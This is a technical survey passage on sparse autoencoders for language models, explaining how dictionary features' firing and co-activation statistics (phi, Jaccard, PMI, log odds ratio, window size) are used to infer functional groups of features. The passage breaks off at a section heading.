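# Inferring functional groups of learned features from conditional co-activation statistics

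## Dictionary features and the statistics of their firing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into interpretable parts called features. An SAE typically has tens of thousands of features, and researchers usually study one by collecting the passages of text on which it responds and writing a short label for what they share. Many concepts, though, involve several features. A functional group is a set of features that together represent one concept or serve one computation. Much of the work on finding such groups relies on statistics about which features respond to the same pieces of text, and which of those remain associated after accounting for the other features active at the time.

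### How an SAE encodes one activation vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, the activation vector $x$. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The entries are hard to interpret one by one because a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. On this explanation, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap, and the overlap does little harm when few features are active at once.

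Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on assumptions that Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) state in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They assume that the network computes features of its input and that each feature has a direction in activation space. They also assume that the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a coefficient, and that nearly all the coefficients are zero on any one input. If these assumptions hold, one can look for the directions by training a second network, the SAE, to reconstruct each activation vector from only a few directions.

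That second network works in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature $i$ has one row in the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. The encoder takes the dot product of this row with $x$ and adds a constant to get the feature's pre-activation $a_i$, which measures how well $x$ matches what the feature detects. The function $\sigma$ then sets most pre-activations to zero, producing the sparse code $z$, with one non-negative number $z_i$ per feature. Each feature also has one column in the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its direction. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by $z_i$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the squared distance between $x$ and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ small while keeping the code sparse, without being given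 a list of concepts. The collection of directions is the dictionary, and some authors call its elements latents or atoms.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained a family of SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with activations from 500 million tokens. The SAE they searched for groups has 32,768 features, eight for each of the activation vector's 4,096 dimensions. On a typical token, about 64 features are active and the rest are zero. The SAE's reconstructions account for about 86% of the variance of the original vectors.

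### Rules for choosing the active features

SAEs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$, and the choice matters when counting firings. The oldest rule for language models is the ReLU, which keeps every positive pre-activation and replaces every negative one with zero. ReLU alone does not make the code sparse enough, so the training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the $z_i$. The number of active features then depends indirectly on the strength of this penalty. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain positive.

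Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by using an older rule, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. In their comparison at 32,768 features, TopK reconstructed the activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity. But TopK uses the same number of features on every token, however much information the token carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this constraint in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. Their rule keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so it fixes only the average number per token.

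An example with four features, two tokens and $k = 2$ shows the difference. The pre-activations are 5, 4, 3 and −1 on the first token and 2, 1, −1 and −2 on the second. The ReLU keeps three features on the first token and two on the second. TopK keeps two on each, so it drops the 3 but keeps the smaller 2 and 1. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens (5, 4, 3 and 2), three of them on the first token and one on the second. In a trained BatchTopK SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found some tokens with a single active feature and others with more than 80.

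After training, a fixed threshold $\theta$ replaces BatchTopK so that a feature's response to a word doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch. The threshold is estimated as the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation that BatchTopK kept, and a feature is active when its pre-activation exceeds $\theta$. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains and runs its SAEs this way. Another common variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature. With a threshold, whether a feature fires depends only on its own pre-activation, whereas under TopK it also depends on how strongly competing features respond. This competition can itself affect the firing statistics.

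### Firing rates

A feature fires, or is active, on a token when $z_i > 0$. Its firing rate $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which this happens. The rates of all features add up to the average number active per token, so the design sets the mean rate at 64/32,768, or one token in 512. The same arithmetic holds in a speech model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* reports a 2026 SAE with 4,096 features and 32 active at a time, whose measured mean rate matches the expected 0.0078.

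Firing rates vary widely around the mean. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, some on as many as half. They removed the part of activation space that these dense features span and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. The high rates therefore reflect something in the language model, such as a running record of position in the sentence, and not just an accident of SAE training. Many dense features also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so two dictionary elements represent a single line in activation space. Dead features are at the other extreme. Gao and colleagues define them as features that do not fire for 10 million tokens. A dead feature has no variance, so its correlation with anything else is undefined.

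Li and colleagues count a feature as firing only when its activation exceeds 1, rather than whenever it exceeds zero, and count two features as co-occurring when both fire somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Elsewhere, co-activation usually means firing on the same token. A pair of features can score high on one of these measures and low on the other.

### From firings to correlations

Running $N$ tokens of text through the language model and the SAE gives one code per token. Stacking these codes as rows gives a data matrix with one column per feature, whose entry $z_{ti}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$. For a million tokens and the dictionary above, the matrix has about 33 billion entries, of which about 64 million are non-zero. Its on/off version replaces each entry with $s_{ti} = 1$ if $z_{ti} > 0$ and $s_{ti} = 0$ otherwise, which keeps only whether a feature fired,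 not how strongly.

Let $p_{ij}$ be the fraction of tokens on which features $i$ and $j$ are both active. If the two fired independently, this fraction would be $p_i p_j$. The covariance is the excess over that baseline, and the correlation rescales it so that it lies between −1 and 1:

$$\Sigma_{ij} = p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j, \qquad r_{ij} = \frac{\Sigma_{ij}}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

For the activation strengths, the covariance is the average product of the two features' deviations from their means, and the correlation is again the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Some authors, including Bhalla and colleagues, write the on/off values as +1 and −1, which multiplies every covariance by four and leaves the correlations unchanged.

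Two independent features that each fire on one token in 512 would fire together about four times in a million tokens. If each instead fires on half of the other's tokens, they fire together about 977 times and their correlation is 0.50. If they never fire together, their correlation is only $-1/511$, or about −0.002, because the joint firing rate expected under independence is already so close to zero that it can barely fall further. For features this rare, correlation therefore shows joint firing clearly but barely shows mutual exclusion.

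| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$, $\hat{x}$ | activation vector of one token; its reconstruction |
| $m$, $k$ | number of features in the dictionary; number active per token (exact or average) |
| $N$ | number of tokens recorded |
| $z_{ti}$, $s_{ti}$ | activation of feature $i$ on token $t$; its on/off version |
| $p_i$, $p_{ij}$ | firing rate of feature $i$; co-activation rate of features $i$ and $j$ |
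| $\Sigma_{ij}$, $r_{ij}$ | covariance; correlation |

### Holding other things fixed

The correlation between two variables ignores all others, which can mislead. Suppose an observer at a street corner notes, at many random moments, whether the next pedestrian holds an open umbrella and whether the next car has its wipers on. It rains 10% of the time. In rain, 80% of pedestrians have umbrellas up and 90% of cars have wipers on, independently of one another; in dry weather, neither ever happens. Umbrellas then appear at 8% of moments, wipers at 9%, and both at 7.2%, ten times the 0.72% expected if they were independent. Their correlation is 0.83. Among rainy moments alone, however, both appear 72% of the time, which is exactly 80% of 90%, and among dry moments neither varies. Umbrellas and wipers therefore have a strong marginal dependence, meaning an association when all other variables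 are ignored, but no conditional dependence given the weather.

Dictionary features can likewise be correlated without depending directly on each other. A feature for referees and a feature for penalty kicks may fire in the same passages because the passages are about football. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish direct dependence from indirect dependence, in which a third feature, or an unobserved variable such as the topic, links the two features. If the dictionary contains a football feature, we can check whether the other two remain associated among tokens on which the football feature has the same value. We can't make this check if no feature in the dictionary tracks the topic.

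Conditional dependence is also hard to measure in practice. The observer at the corner had only one variable to hold fixed and could sort the moments into two piles. For a pair of features in a dictionary of 32,768, there are 32,766 others to hold fixed, and hardly any two tokens in a corpus will share the same pattern across all of them. This makes sorting impractical, so every method for measuring conditional dependence at this scale has to assume a mathematical form for how the features depend on one another.

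### Why single features are often the wrong unit

These statistics matter largely because a feature often does not stand for exactly one concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens. In feature splitting, a concept that one feature covers in a small dictionary is divided among several in a larger one, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire where it should because a more specific one has taken over its role. For example, a feature for words starting with S does not fire on "short" because the feature for "short" already carries that information. *Many Are My Names*, a 2026 analysis of chatbot personas, cites benchmark averages of roughly 1.5 to 3 dictionary features per underlying feature. Because two or three features may share a concept's firings, the analysis accepts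 a feature as characteristic of certain tokens if it fires in 40% of the samples.

The days of the week are the best-studied case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) sorted the roughly 25,000 features of an SAE for the small language model GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions. When they rebuilt activation vectors from one of these clusters alone, the days appeared in calendar order around a circle. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so no single direction can contain it. In a toy experiment, they also trained SAEs on points from a plain circle. When ten features were available, they spread out around the circle, which has no natural choice of positions for them.

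Different SAEs may therefore divide the same circle differently, and Bhalla and colleagues found something close to this. When they compared SAEs of several designs, individual feature directions matched only weakly across designs, but the coordinates that the features jointly gave to points on a particular structure, such as the circle of days, matched well. This is a good reason to prefer groups to single features, since the group is what carries over from one dictionary to the next.

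Whether the circle of days represents continuous time is less settled than the early work suggested. Engels and colleagues saw "very early" and "very late" shift a day's representation towards its neighbours, which fits a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found seven separate states arranged in a circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering the model part of the way towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour it predicted. On this account the days still form one family, but normally only one of them applies to a given token.

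A list of labels doesn't show how features are related. Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues examined had some features that respond to the last digit of a year, firing on every tenth year, and others that carry information about the decade. Identifying 1987 takes both kinds, but a list of more than 30,000 labels would not connect "years ending in 7" with "the 1980s". The dictionary has about 537 million possible pairs of features, too many to read through. Labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

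The relations between features therefore have to come from the data matrix, and it is hard to know which of its statistics reveal the features that belong together. Joint firing is the obvious candidate, and it would link "years ending in 7" to "the 1980s". But a feature for Monday and a feature for Tuesday might never fire on the same token, and their correlation would then be indistinguishable from that of two unrelated rare features. Within a window of 256 tokens the two days may well co-occur, since texts that mention one day often mention another, but so will everything else that turns up in timetables and diaries. Using windows of that width, Li and colleagues divided a dictionary of about 16,000 features into two halves, one active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. A statistic suited to finding thousands of features that share a kind of document may entirely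 miss a handful that share a subject, such as the days of the week, and vice versa, though both groups belong together in some sense.

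## What makes a set of features a functional group

The features in a functional group can be alternatives, such as Monday and Tuesday, or parts of one description, such as "years ending in 7" and "the 1980s". These two relations produce different firing patterns, and the term "functional group" also covers two others.

| Relation | What relates the two features | Expected dependence on the same token |
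|---|---|---|
| Combining | They fire together and each supplies part of a description | Positive |
| Replacing | Either can fire in the same kind of context, but not both at once | Negative, though barely below zero if both are rare |
| Near-duplication | Their directions are almost the same | Strongly positive if they fire on the same tokens, negative if they divide the tokens between them |
| Shared effect | They change later computation in the same way | Any sign |

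### Combining and replacing

Linguists have long distinguished between words that combine and words that can replace each other. Sahlgren (2008) traces this distinction to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure in *The distributional hypothesis*. Two words have a syntagmatic relation when they combine in a stretch of text, as "wolf" and "hungry" do in "the wolf is hungry". They have a paradigmatic relation when they can fill the same slot, so that choosing one excludes the other, as with "hungry" and "thirsty" in that sentence.

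Sahlgren argues that we can find words that combine by counting which words occur together, and words that replace one another by counting the neighbours they share. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) gives the example of "father" and "dad", which seldom occur together but tend to occur with the same other words.

Two dictionary features combine if they fire together more often than they would if they were independent, $p_{ij} > p_i p_j$. They replace each other if $p_{ij}$ is close to zero and they fire in similar contexts. Exclusion alone is not enough, since a Monday feature and a feature for semicolons in computer code also never fire together. Exclusion does tell us a little more about features than about words, because dozens of features can fire on a single token, while any two words exclude each other at a given position in a sentence.

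To measure shared neighbours, one can list how often every other feature fires on the token just before or after a given feature, then compare the lists. Suppose "on" precedes the Monday feature 600 times and "morning" follows it 200 times, while the counts for Tuesday are 500 and 150. Monday and Tuesday never co-activate, but the cosine between their lists is above 0.99. The semicolon feature has different neighbours, so its cosine with both days is near zero.

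Grouping features by their shared neighbours may put opposites in the same group. The words "hot" and "cold" appear in the same positions in sentences, and Sahlgren concedes that simple models that group words this way cannot tell synonyms from antonyms.

Whether two features combine or replace each other also depends on the window. Features for Monday and Tuesday replace each other on a single token but can combine within a 256-token block, so a claim about either relation needs to specify the window.

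### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates have almost the same direction, but this doesn't determine when they fire. If their encoder rows also match, they fire on the same tokens and their correlation is close to 1. A penalty on the sum of activations does little to prevent this, because one feature active at strength 4 receives the same penalty as two identical features each active at strength 2. Under TopK, however, a second copy takes up one of the $k$ active features allowed per token.

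Feature splitting can produce near-duplicates that never fire together. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) model a split in which one dictionary has a single parent feature and another has several children. The children share the parent's direction, and each fires on its own portion of the parent's tokens. They measure activation similarity as the average product of two features' activations, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Any two children have a similarity of 0 with each other. If two children divide the parent's squared activation equally, each has a similarity of $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, with the parent. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) similarly describe splitting as dividing the inputs on which a feature applies while keeping its function. Recombining the children therefore restores the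 range of one feature and adds no new concept.

Some near-duplicate features have no firing statistics. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They found that in several of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their own. In the SAE they examined more closely, none of those neighbours fired in more than 250 million tokens.

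### Features with the same effect

A feature's firing and its effect come from different weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder row as reading from the activation vector and the decoder column as writing a direction to it. The rest of the network then determines what effect that direction has. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) likewise separates features that mainly respond to patterns in the input from those that mainly influence the output.

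Suvorikova and colleagues define a feature's effect on a token as the change in the model's output when its contribution is removed. They then compare two features by the average inner product of their effects, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For small changes, a matrix $J$ approximately converts a change in the activation vector into a change in the output. If $J$ is the same on every token, the causal similarity of features $i$ and $j$ is a product of two terms:

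$$s_{ij} = \rho_{ij} \cdot \cos(J d_i,\, J d_j)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the activation similarity of features $i$ and $j$, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions. The cosine compares their effects, and it can take any value regardless of $\rho_{ij}$.

Two features can always fire together and still push the output in opposite directions. In a construction by Suvorikova and colleagues, the features' directions are proportional to $u + \epsilon v$ and $u - \epsilon v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors and later layers are sensitive to $v$ but not to $u$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cosine between the directions is 0.98, so the features look like near-duplicates. If they always fire with equal strength, their activation similarity is 1 and their causal similarity is −1. Removing either feature shifts the output, but removing both changes nothing, because their $v$ components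 cancel. The two form a group if the definition requires only co-activation, but not if it requires similar effects. One could also say that they belong together because they jointly serve a computation that keeps the output where it is.

Two features can also push the output the same way when they fire, without ever firing together. Suppose the activation vector is always a fixed direction multiplied by a strength $z$, and two features both have that direction. One fires when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when $z$ is above 2. Their causal similarity is 0 because $\rho_{ij}$ is 0. So even a measure based on interventions misses this pair unless it compares each feature's effect on the tokens where that feature fires.

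Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense features in trained SAEs that exclude each other and push in opposite directions. In some pairs, the active feature often switches when the topic of the text changes. In one passage, one feature fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes the pairs to the requirement that activations be non-negative, which splits a variable that is usually present into a positive and a negative part. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow activations of both signs. Their exclusion is easy to see in the data because the features fire often. Two features that each fire on 30% of tokens and never together have a correlation of −0.43, whereas two rare features that never fire together have a correlation close to zero.

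A definition based on "the same effect" must also state the contexts in which effects are compared. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that few features in Gemma-2-2B changed the output in one consistent direction when each was removed across many prompts. The paper distinguishes value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying an earlier word. A copying feature promotes whichever word the prompt calls for, so two copying features could serve the same computation without ever promoting the same word. Comparing only their output changes would put them in different groups.

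### Concepts that vary continuously

Years, colours and temperatures each span a range of values. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that the activation vectors for these concepts lie on smooth, low-dimensional shapes. Colours lie on a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. When the researchers gradually moved the activation vector from one typical value to another, the model's colour names and temperature descriptions also changed smoothly. Individual dictionary features covered overlapping parts of these shapes, much as a neuron in the visual system responds to a limited range of angles.

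A group like this has both positive and negative dependences between its features. Suppose a text mentions temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 40 degrees, and features cover the ranges 0–10, 5–15, 10–20 and so on. Among tokens that give a temperature, the 0–10 and 5–15 features have a correlation of +1/3, while the 0–10 and 10–20 features have a correlation of −1/3. If only one token in a thousand gives a temperature, the correlations over the whole corpus are 0.50 for the overlapping pair and −0.00025 for the other. Positive correlations therefore link the group as a chain, in which distant members are connected only through the features between them. If the ranges do not overlap at all, a case that Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, no positive correlations link the features, and the only remaining dependence is that they exclude one another.

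Features for years can both combine with and replace one another within a single group. The feature for years ending in 7 combines with the feature for the 1980s and replaces the feature for years ending in 8. A method that detects only positive links would connect the final-digit features to the decade features but not directly to one another.

### Why an SAE might cover a curve with many features

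An SAE can represent every point on a circle with four features, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, but adding more features can lower the loss. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. This happens because extra features reduce the sparsity penalty. A point halfway between two perpendicular features requires an activation of 0.71 from each, a total of 1.41, whereas a feature pointing straight at it requires an activation of only 1. With evenly spaced features and exact reconstruction, the average total activation around the circle is 1.27 for four features, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for twenty-four.

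The model by Michaud and colleagues asks what this gain does to the rest of the dictionary. It treats the activation vector as a sum of concepts, each present on a small fraction of tokens, and assumes that every dictionary feature serves exactly one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. Training then amounts to dividing $m$ dictionary features among the concepts:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_c q_c\, L_c(n_c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c n_c = m$$

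Here $q_c$ is the frequency of concept $c$, $n_c$ is the number of features it receives, and $L_c$ is the remaining loss when the concept is present. If each concept is either present or absent, one feature per concept is enough, so the best dictionary gives one feature to each of the $m$ most common concepts.

Curved concepts can keep absorbing features. Suppose the concept of rank $c$ has a frequency proportional to $c^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and its loss falls as $n_c^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, an extra feature must bring the same gain wherever it goes, which makes $n_c$ proportional to $c^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

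- If $\beta > \alpha$, adding features to a curve soon stops paying, and the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to $m$.
- If $\beta < \alpha$, common curves take most of the new features, and the number of concepts covered grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger covers only about five times as many concepts.

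The imbalance can be severe even when only one concept is curved. In a simulation where the loss fell slowly for only the most common concept, an SAE with 100 million features covered 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because they know neither exponent for a real language model. Their best evidence against it comes from toy data in which the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. The loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This is probably because a ReLU feature needs a negative constant to fire only on a narrow arc, and that constant distorts the reconstructed length when lengths vary. Distance from the centre also varies in the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in a real model. The Gemma Scope SAEs also lack the large numbers of live, nearly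 parallel features that dense covering of a curve should produce. But Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs spread a curve over many more features than its dimension requires. Moderate covering therefore looks common, but extreme covering remains hypothetical. In both cases, the size of a group depends on the dictionary's size and training as well as on the concept.

### What firing statistics can detect

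Combining is the easiest relation to detect because it means that features fire together. The remaining difficulty is separating features that jointly describe something from features that merely share a topic.

Replacing is detectable in principle, but rarely from the correlation of a single pair of features. It can be detected through shared neighbours, or by looking only at tokens where the slot occurs. If seven day features fire equally often and exactly one fires on each token that names a weekday, any two of them have a correlation of −1/6 among those tokens. The slot has to be identified independently of the features being tested, for example by a general weekday feature or by the surrounding words, because selecting tokens on which at least one of two features fires makes even independent features look mutually exclusive. Two independent features that each fire on one token in 512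 have a correlation of −0.998 within such a selection.

Firing statistics can suggest which features are near-duplicates but cannot confirm it. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have perpendicular directions and an activation similarity of 1, or identical directions and a similarity of 0, even in an SAE that reconstructs its input exactly. Comparing the columns of the decoder matrix shows whether two features are near-duplicates and requires no intervention.

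Firing statistics cannot establish that features share an effect. Suppose two language models are identical up to the layer where the SAE reads and different afterwards. They produce the same data matrix, so every marginal or conditional statistic computed from it is the same for both, but a given pair of features may have matching effects in one model and opposite effects in the other. The weights after that layer can be used to predict a feature's effect. Liu and Deng estimate which output words a feature promotes by projecting its direction onto the model's vocabulary, and they check the estimate by setting the feature to zero. Such a check has to cover many prompts, since a feature that supports copying may promote a different word in each.

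## Raw co-activation measures and what they find

The simplest search for groups takes two features at a time and counts. Each of the $N$ recorded tokens falls into one of four cells:

| | $j$ active | $j$ inactive |
|---|---|---|
| $i$ active | $n_{11}$ | $n_{10}$ |
| $i$ inactive | $n_{01}$ | $n_{00}$ |

Any measure computed from these four counts is marginal because it doesn't depend on any other feature. There are many such measures, and they disagree most when one feature fires far more often than the other.

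### Five measures from four counts

Let $n_i = n_{11} + n_{10}$ be the number of tokens on which feature $i$ fires, and $n_j = n_{11} + n_{01}$ the number for feature $j$. Five common measures are:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_i + n_j - n_{11}}, \qquad P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{11}}{n_i}$$

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00} - n_{10}\,n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i\,(N-n_i)\,n_j\,(N-n_j)}}$$

$$\text{PMI} = \ln\frac{N\,n_{11}}{n_i\,n_j}, \qquad \text{log odds ratio} = \ln\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}$$

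The Jaccard index divides the joint firings by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two features fires. The conditional co-activation probability $P(j \mid i)$ is the share of $i$'s tokens on which $j$ also fires, so each pair has two values, one for each direction. The phi coefficient is the on/off correlation $r_{ij}$ from the first section, rewritten in counts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more often the features fire together than independence predicts. The log odds ratio compares the odds that $j$ is active when $i$ is active, $n_{11}$ to $n_{10}$, with the odds when $i$ is inactive, $n_{01}$ to $n_{00}$. Phi, PMI and the log odds ratio are zero for independent features, but the Jaccard index and the conditional probability have no fixed value in that case.

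Suppose a feature for the word "offside" fires on 200 tokens in a million. Here is how it scores with four possible partners:

| | Equally rare partner | Partner 100 times more common | Parent, always active with "offside" | Unrelated dense feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's firings | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Joint firings | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
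| P(partner given "offside") | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| P("offside" given partner) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Phi | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.099 | 0 |
| PMI | 7.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Log odds ratio | 9.2 | 3.9 | infinite | 0 |

### When one feature is far more common

The equally rare partner and the common partner both fire on half of the "offside" tokens. Yet making the partner a hundred times more common cuts the Jaccard index from 0.33 to 0.005 and phi from 0.50 to 0.048. The log odds ratio also falls, but its fall reflects a real difference in association. The rare partner is active on about one in 10,000 of the other tokens and the common one on about one in 50, so it is less surprising to find the common one on half of the "offside" tokens.

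The parent feature is active on every "offside" token, which is the strongest association these firing rates allow, and phi is still only 0.099. Joint firings cannot outnumber the firings of the rarer feature. Setting $p_{ij} = p_i$ in the formula for the correlation, with $i$ as the rarer feature, gives phi's ceiling:

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_i\,(1-p_j)}{p_j\,(1-p_i)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_i}{p_j}} \quad \text{when both are rare}$$

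The Jaccard index has an even lower ceiling, $p_i/p_j$. These limits matter for grouping because general features and their specific children usually differ in frequency. A graph that keeps only links with phi above 0.2 will connect two equally rare features that share a little over a fifth of their tokens, but it won't connect a child to a parent more than about 25 times as common, even if the child never fires without the parent. Dividing phi by its ceiling removes the limit, but then a feature that has fired only once gets a perfect score with a common feature that happened to be active on that token.

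The conditional probability of the parent given the child is 1, so this measure avoids the ceiling in that direction. But it also gives the unrelated dense feature a score of 0.5, as high as a real partner's. Bhalla and colleagues raise the same problem with raw counts, where features that fire on almost everything co-activate with everything and dominate the results.

PMI has the opposite bias, towards rare pairs. Two features that each fire once in a million tokens, on the same token, have a PMI of 13.8, higher than any value in the table. A list of pairs sorted by PMI therefore tends to start with coincidences unless one requires a minimum number of joint firings. The log odds ratio has no upper bound, but it becomes infinite whenever an off-diagonal cell is empty. A common remedy is to add one half to every cell, which brings the parent's score down to 9.9.

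The log odds ratio is also the better measure of mutual exclusion, provided the features are common enough. Suppose two features each fire on 20,000 tokens in a million and never together. Independence predicts 400 joint firings, yet phi is only −0.02, while the corrected log odds ratio is −6.7. For rare features, a joint count of zero is uninformative under both measures, and adding a half to each count can make the log odds ratio misleading. Two features with 200 firings each and no joint firings get a log odds ratio of +2.5, which wrongly suggests that they tend to fire together.

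Li and colleagues compared phi and the Jaccard index with three other measures. The Dice coefficient, $2n_{11}/(n_i+n_j)$, always ranks pairs in the same order as the Jaccard index. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two conditional probabilities, so it has the same problem with dense features as they do. The simple matching coefficient is the fraction of tokens on which the two features are both on or both off, and in sparse data both are off on most of these tokens. Two unrelated features that each fire 200 times therefore score 0.9996, while "offside" and its parent score 0.980.

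### How the window turns topic into relatedness

The same formulas apply to longer windows of text, where a feature counts as active if it fires anywhere in the window. Suppose 1% of a corpus is about football, in stretches much longer than 256 tokens. A referee feature and a penalty feature each fire on 1% of the football tokens, independently of one another, and nowhere else. Their phi across individual tokens is 0.01. In a 256-token block about football, each has a 92% chance of firing at least once, so most of these blocks contain both, and phi across all blocks is 0.92. With whole documents as windows, phi is even closer to 1, although the relation between the two features is the same in all three cases.

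A short window weakens this effect on phi but does not remove the topic's influence. Even on the same token, the two features fire together 100 times as often as independence predicts, so their PMI is 4.6, the same as for blocks. Using single tokens as the unit mainly reduces the topic's effect in analyses that rank pairs by phi or the Jaccard index.

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used a biology textbook to measure the effect of the window. Their SAEs had about 65,000 features each and were trained on two neighbouring layers of a Gemma 2 model. Before counting co-activations, they removed features that were not specific to biology. To identify these, they compared each feature's activity on the textbook with its activity on a history and a geology textbook, then ran an automated check of whether example sentences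 supported the feature's label. This filter removes punctuation and formatting features that would otherwise link to everything. Other studies rely on the choice of measure to handle this problem.

Winnicki and colleagues counted a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeded that feature's threshold, and as present in a longer unit if any sentence in the unit contained it. They linked features by the Jaccard index and assigned each feature to the chapter where it was most prominent. Links between features from the same chapter made up 87% of the total link weight with sentences as windows, 81% with paragraphs, 58% with subchapters and 23% with whole chapters. With whole chapters as windows, features from the same chapter were 98% as far apart in the graph as features from different chapters.

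The filter favoured features concentrated in particular chapters, which explains some of the agreement with the book's structure. It cannot explain the decline, because all four graphs use the same filtered features. The decline probably occurs because many biology features appear at least once in most chapters, and a chapter-long window counts one appearance the same as fifty. Short windows also retain much of the information about topic, since a graph built from single sentences still groups features largely by chapter, even though chapter labels were not used to place its links.

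### Two halves of a dictionary

The split of a dictionary into a code-and-mathematics half and an English half, described in the first section, was found using long windows of text. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, through Gemma-2-2b and recorded the activations of an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12. Each window was a 256-token block, and they took at most four per document, so there were at most 200,000 windows. An average of 41 features are active per token in this SAE, or about 10,500 firings per window, though they counted only activations above 1, which removes some of these.

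They turned the block counts into a matrix of pairwise scores and applied spectral clustering, which treats the scores as link strengths in a graph and splits the graph into reasonably large parts with little total link strength between them. Using three clusters instead of two mainly divided the English half into features active on chat and parliamentary debate and features active on long scientific papers. All five co-occurrence measures recovered the code-and-mathematics cluster.

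Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether features that fire in the same documents also have similar decoder directions. First, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and measured how much knowing a feature's cluster in one grouping reveals about its cluster in the other. The null model shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters. Second, they trained a logistic regression to predict a feature's co-occurrence cluster from its direction, with random directions as the null model. Phi gave the best match with the directions in both tests, with results 954 standard deviations from the null model in the first and 74 in the second.

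These figures rule out chance, but they don't show that the relation between firing and direction is strong. Both null models assume no relation, and with 16,000 features even a weak one would lie many standard deviations from the null. The figures also don't measure how useful the clusters are. Agreement with decoder directions is a questionable reason to prefer phi for finding functional groups. Bhalla and colleagues point out that features which together span a concept's subspace can have nearly perpendicular directions, so a measure that tracks direction closely could miss them.

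### Families and clusters in 2024

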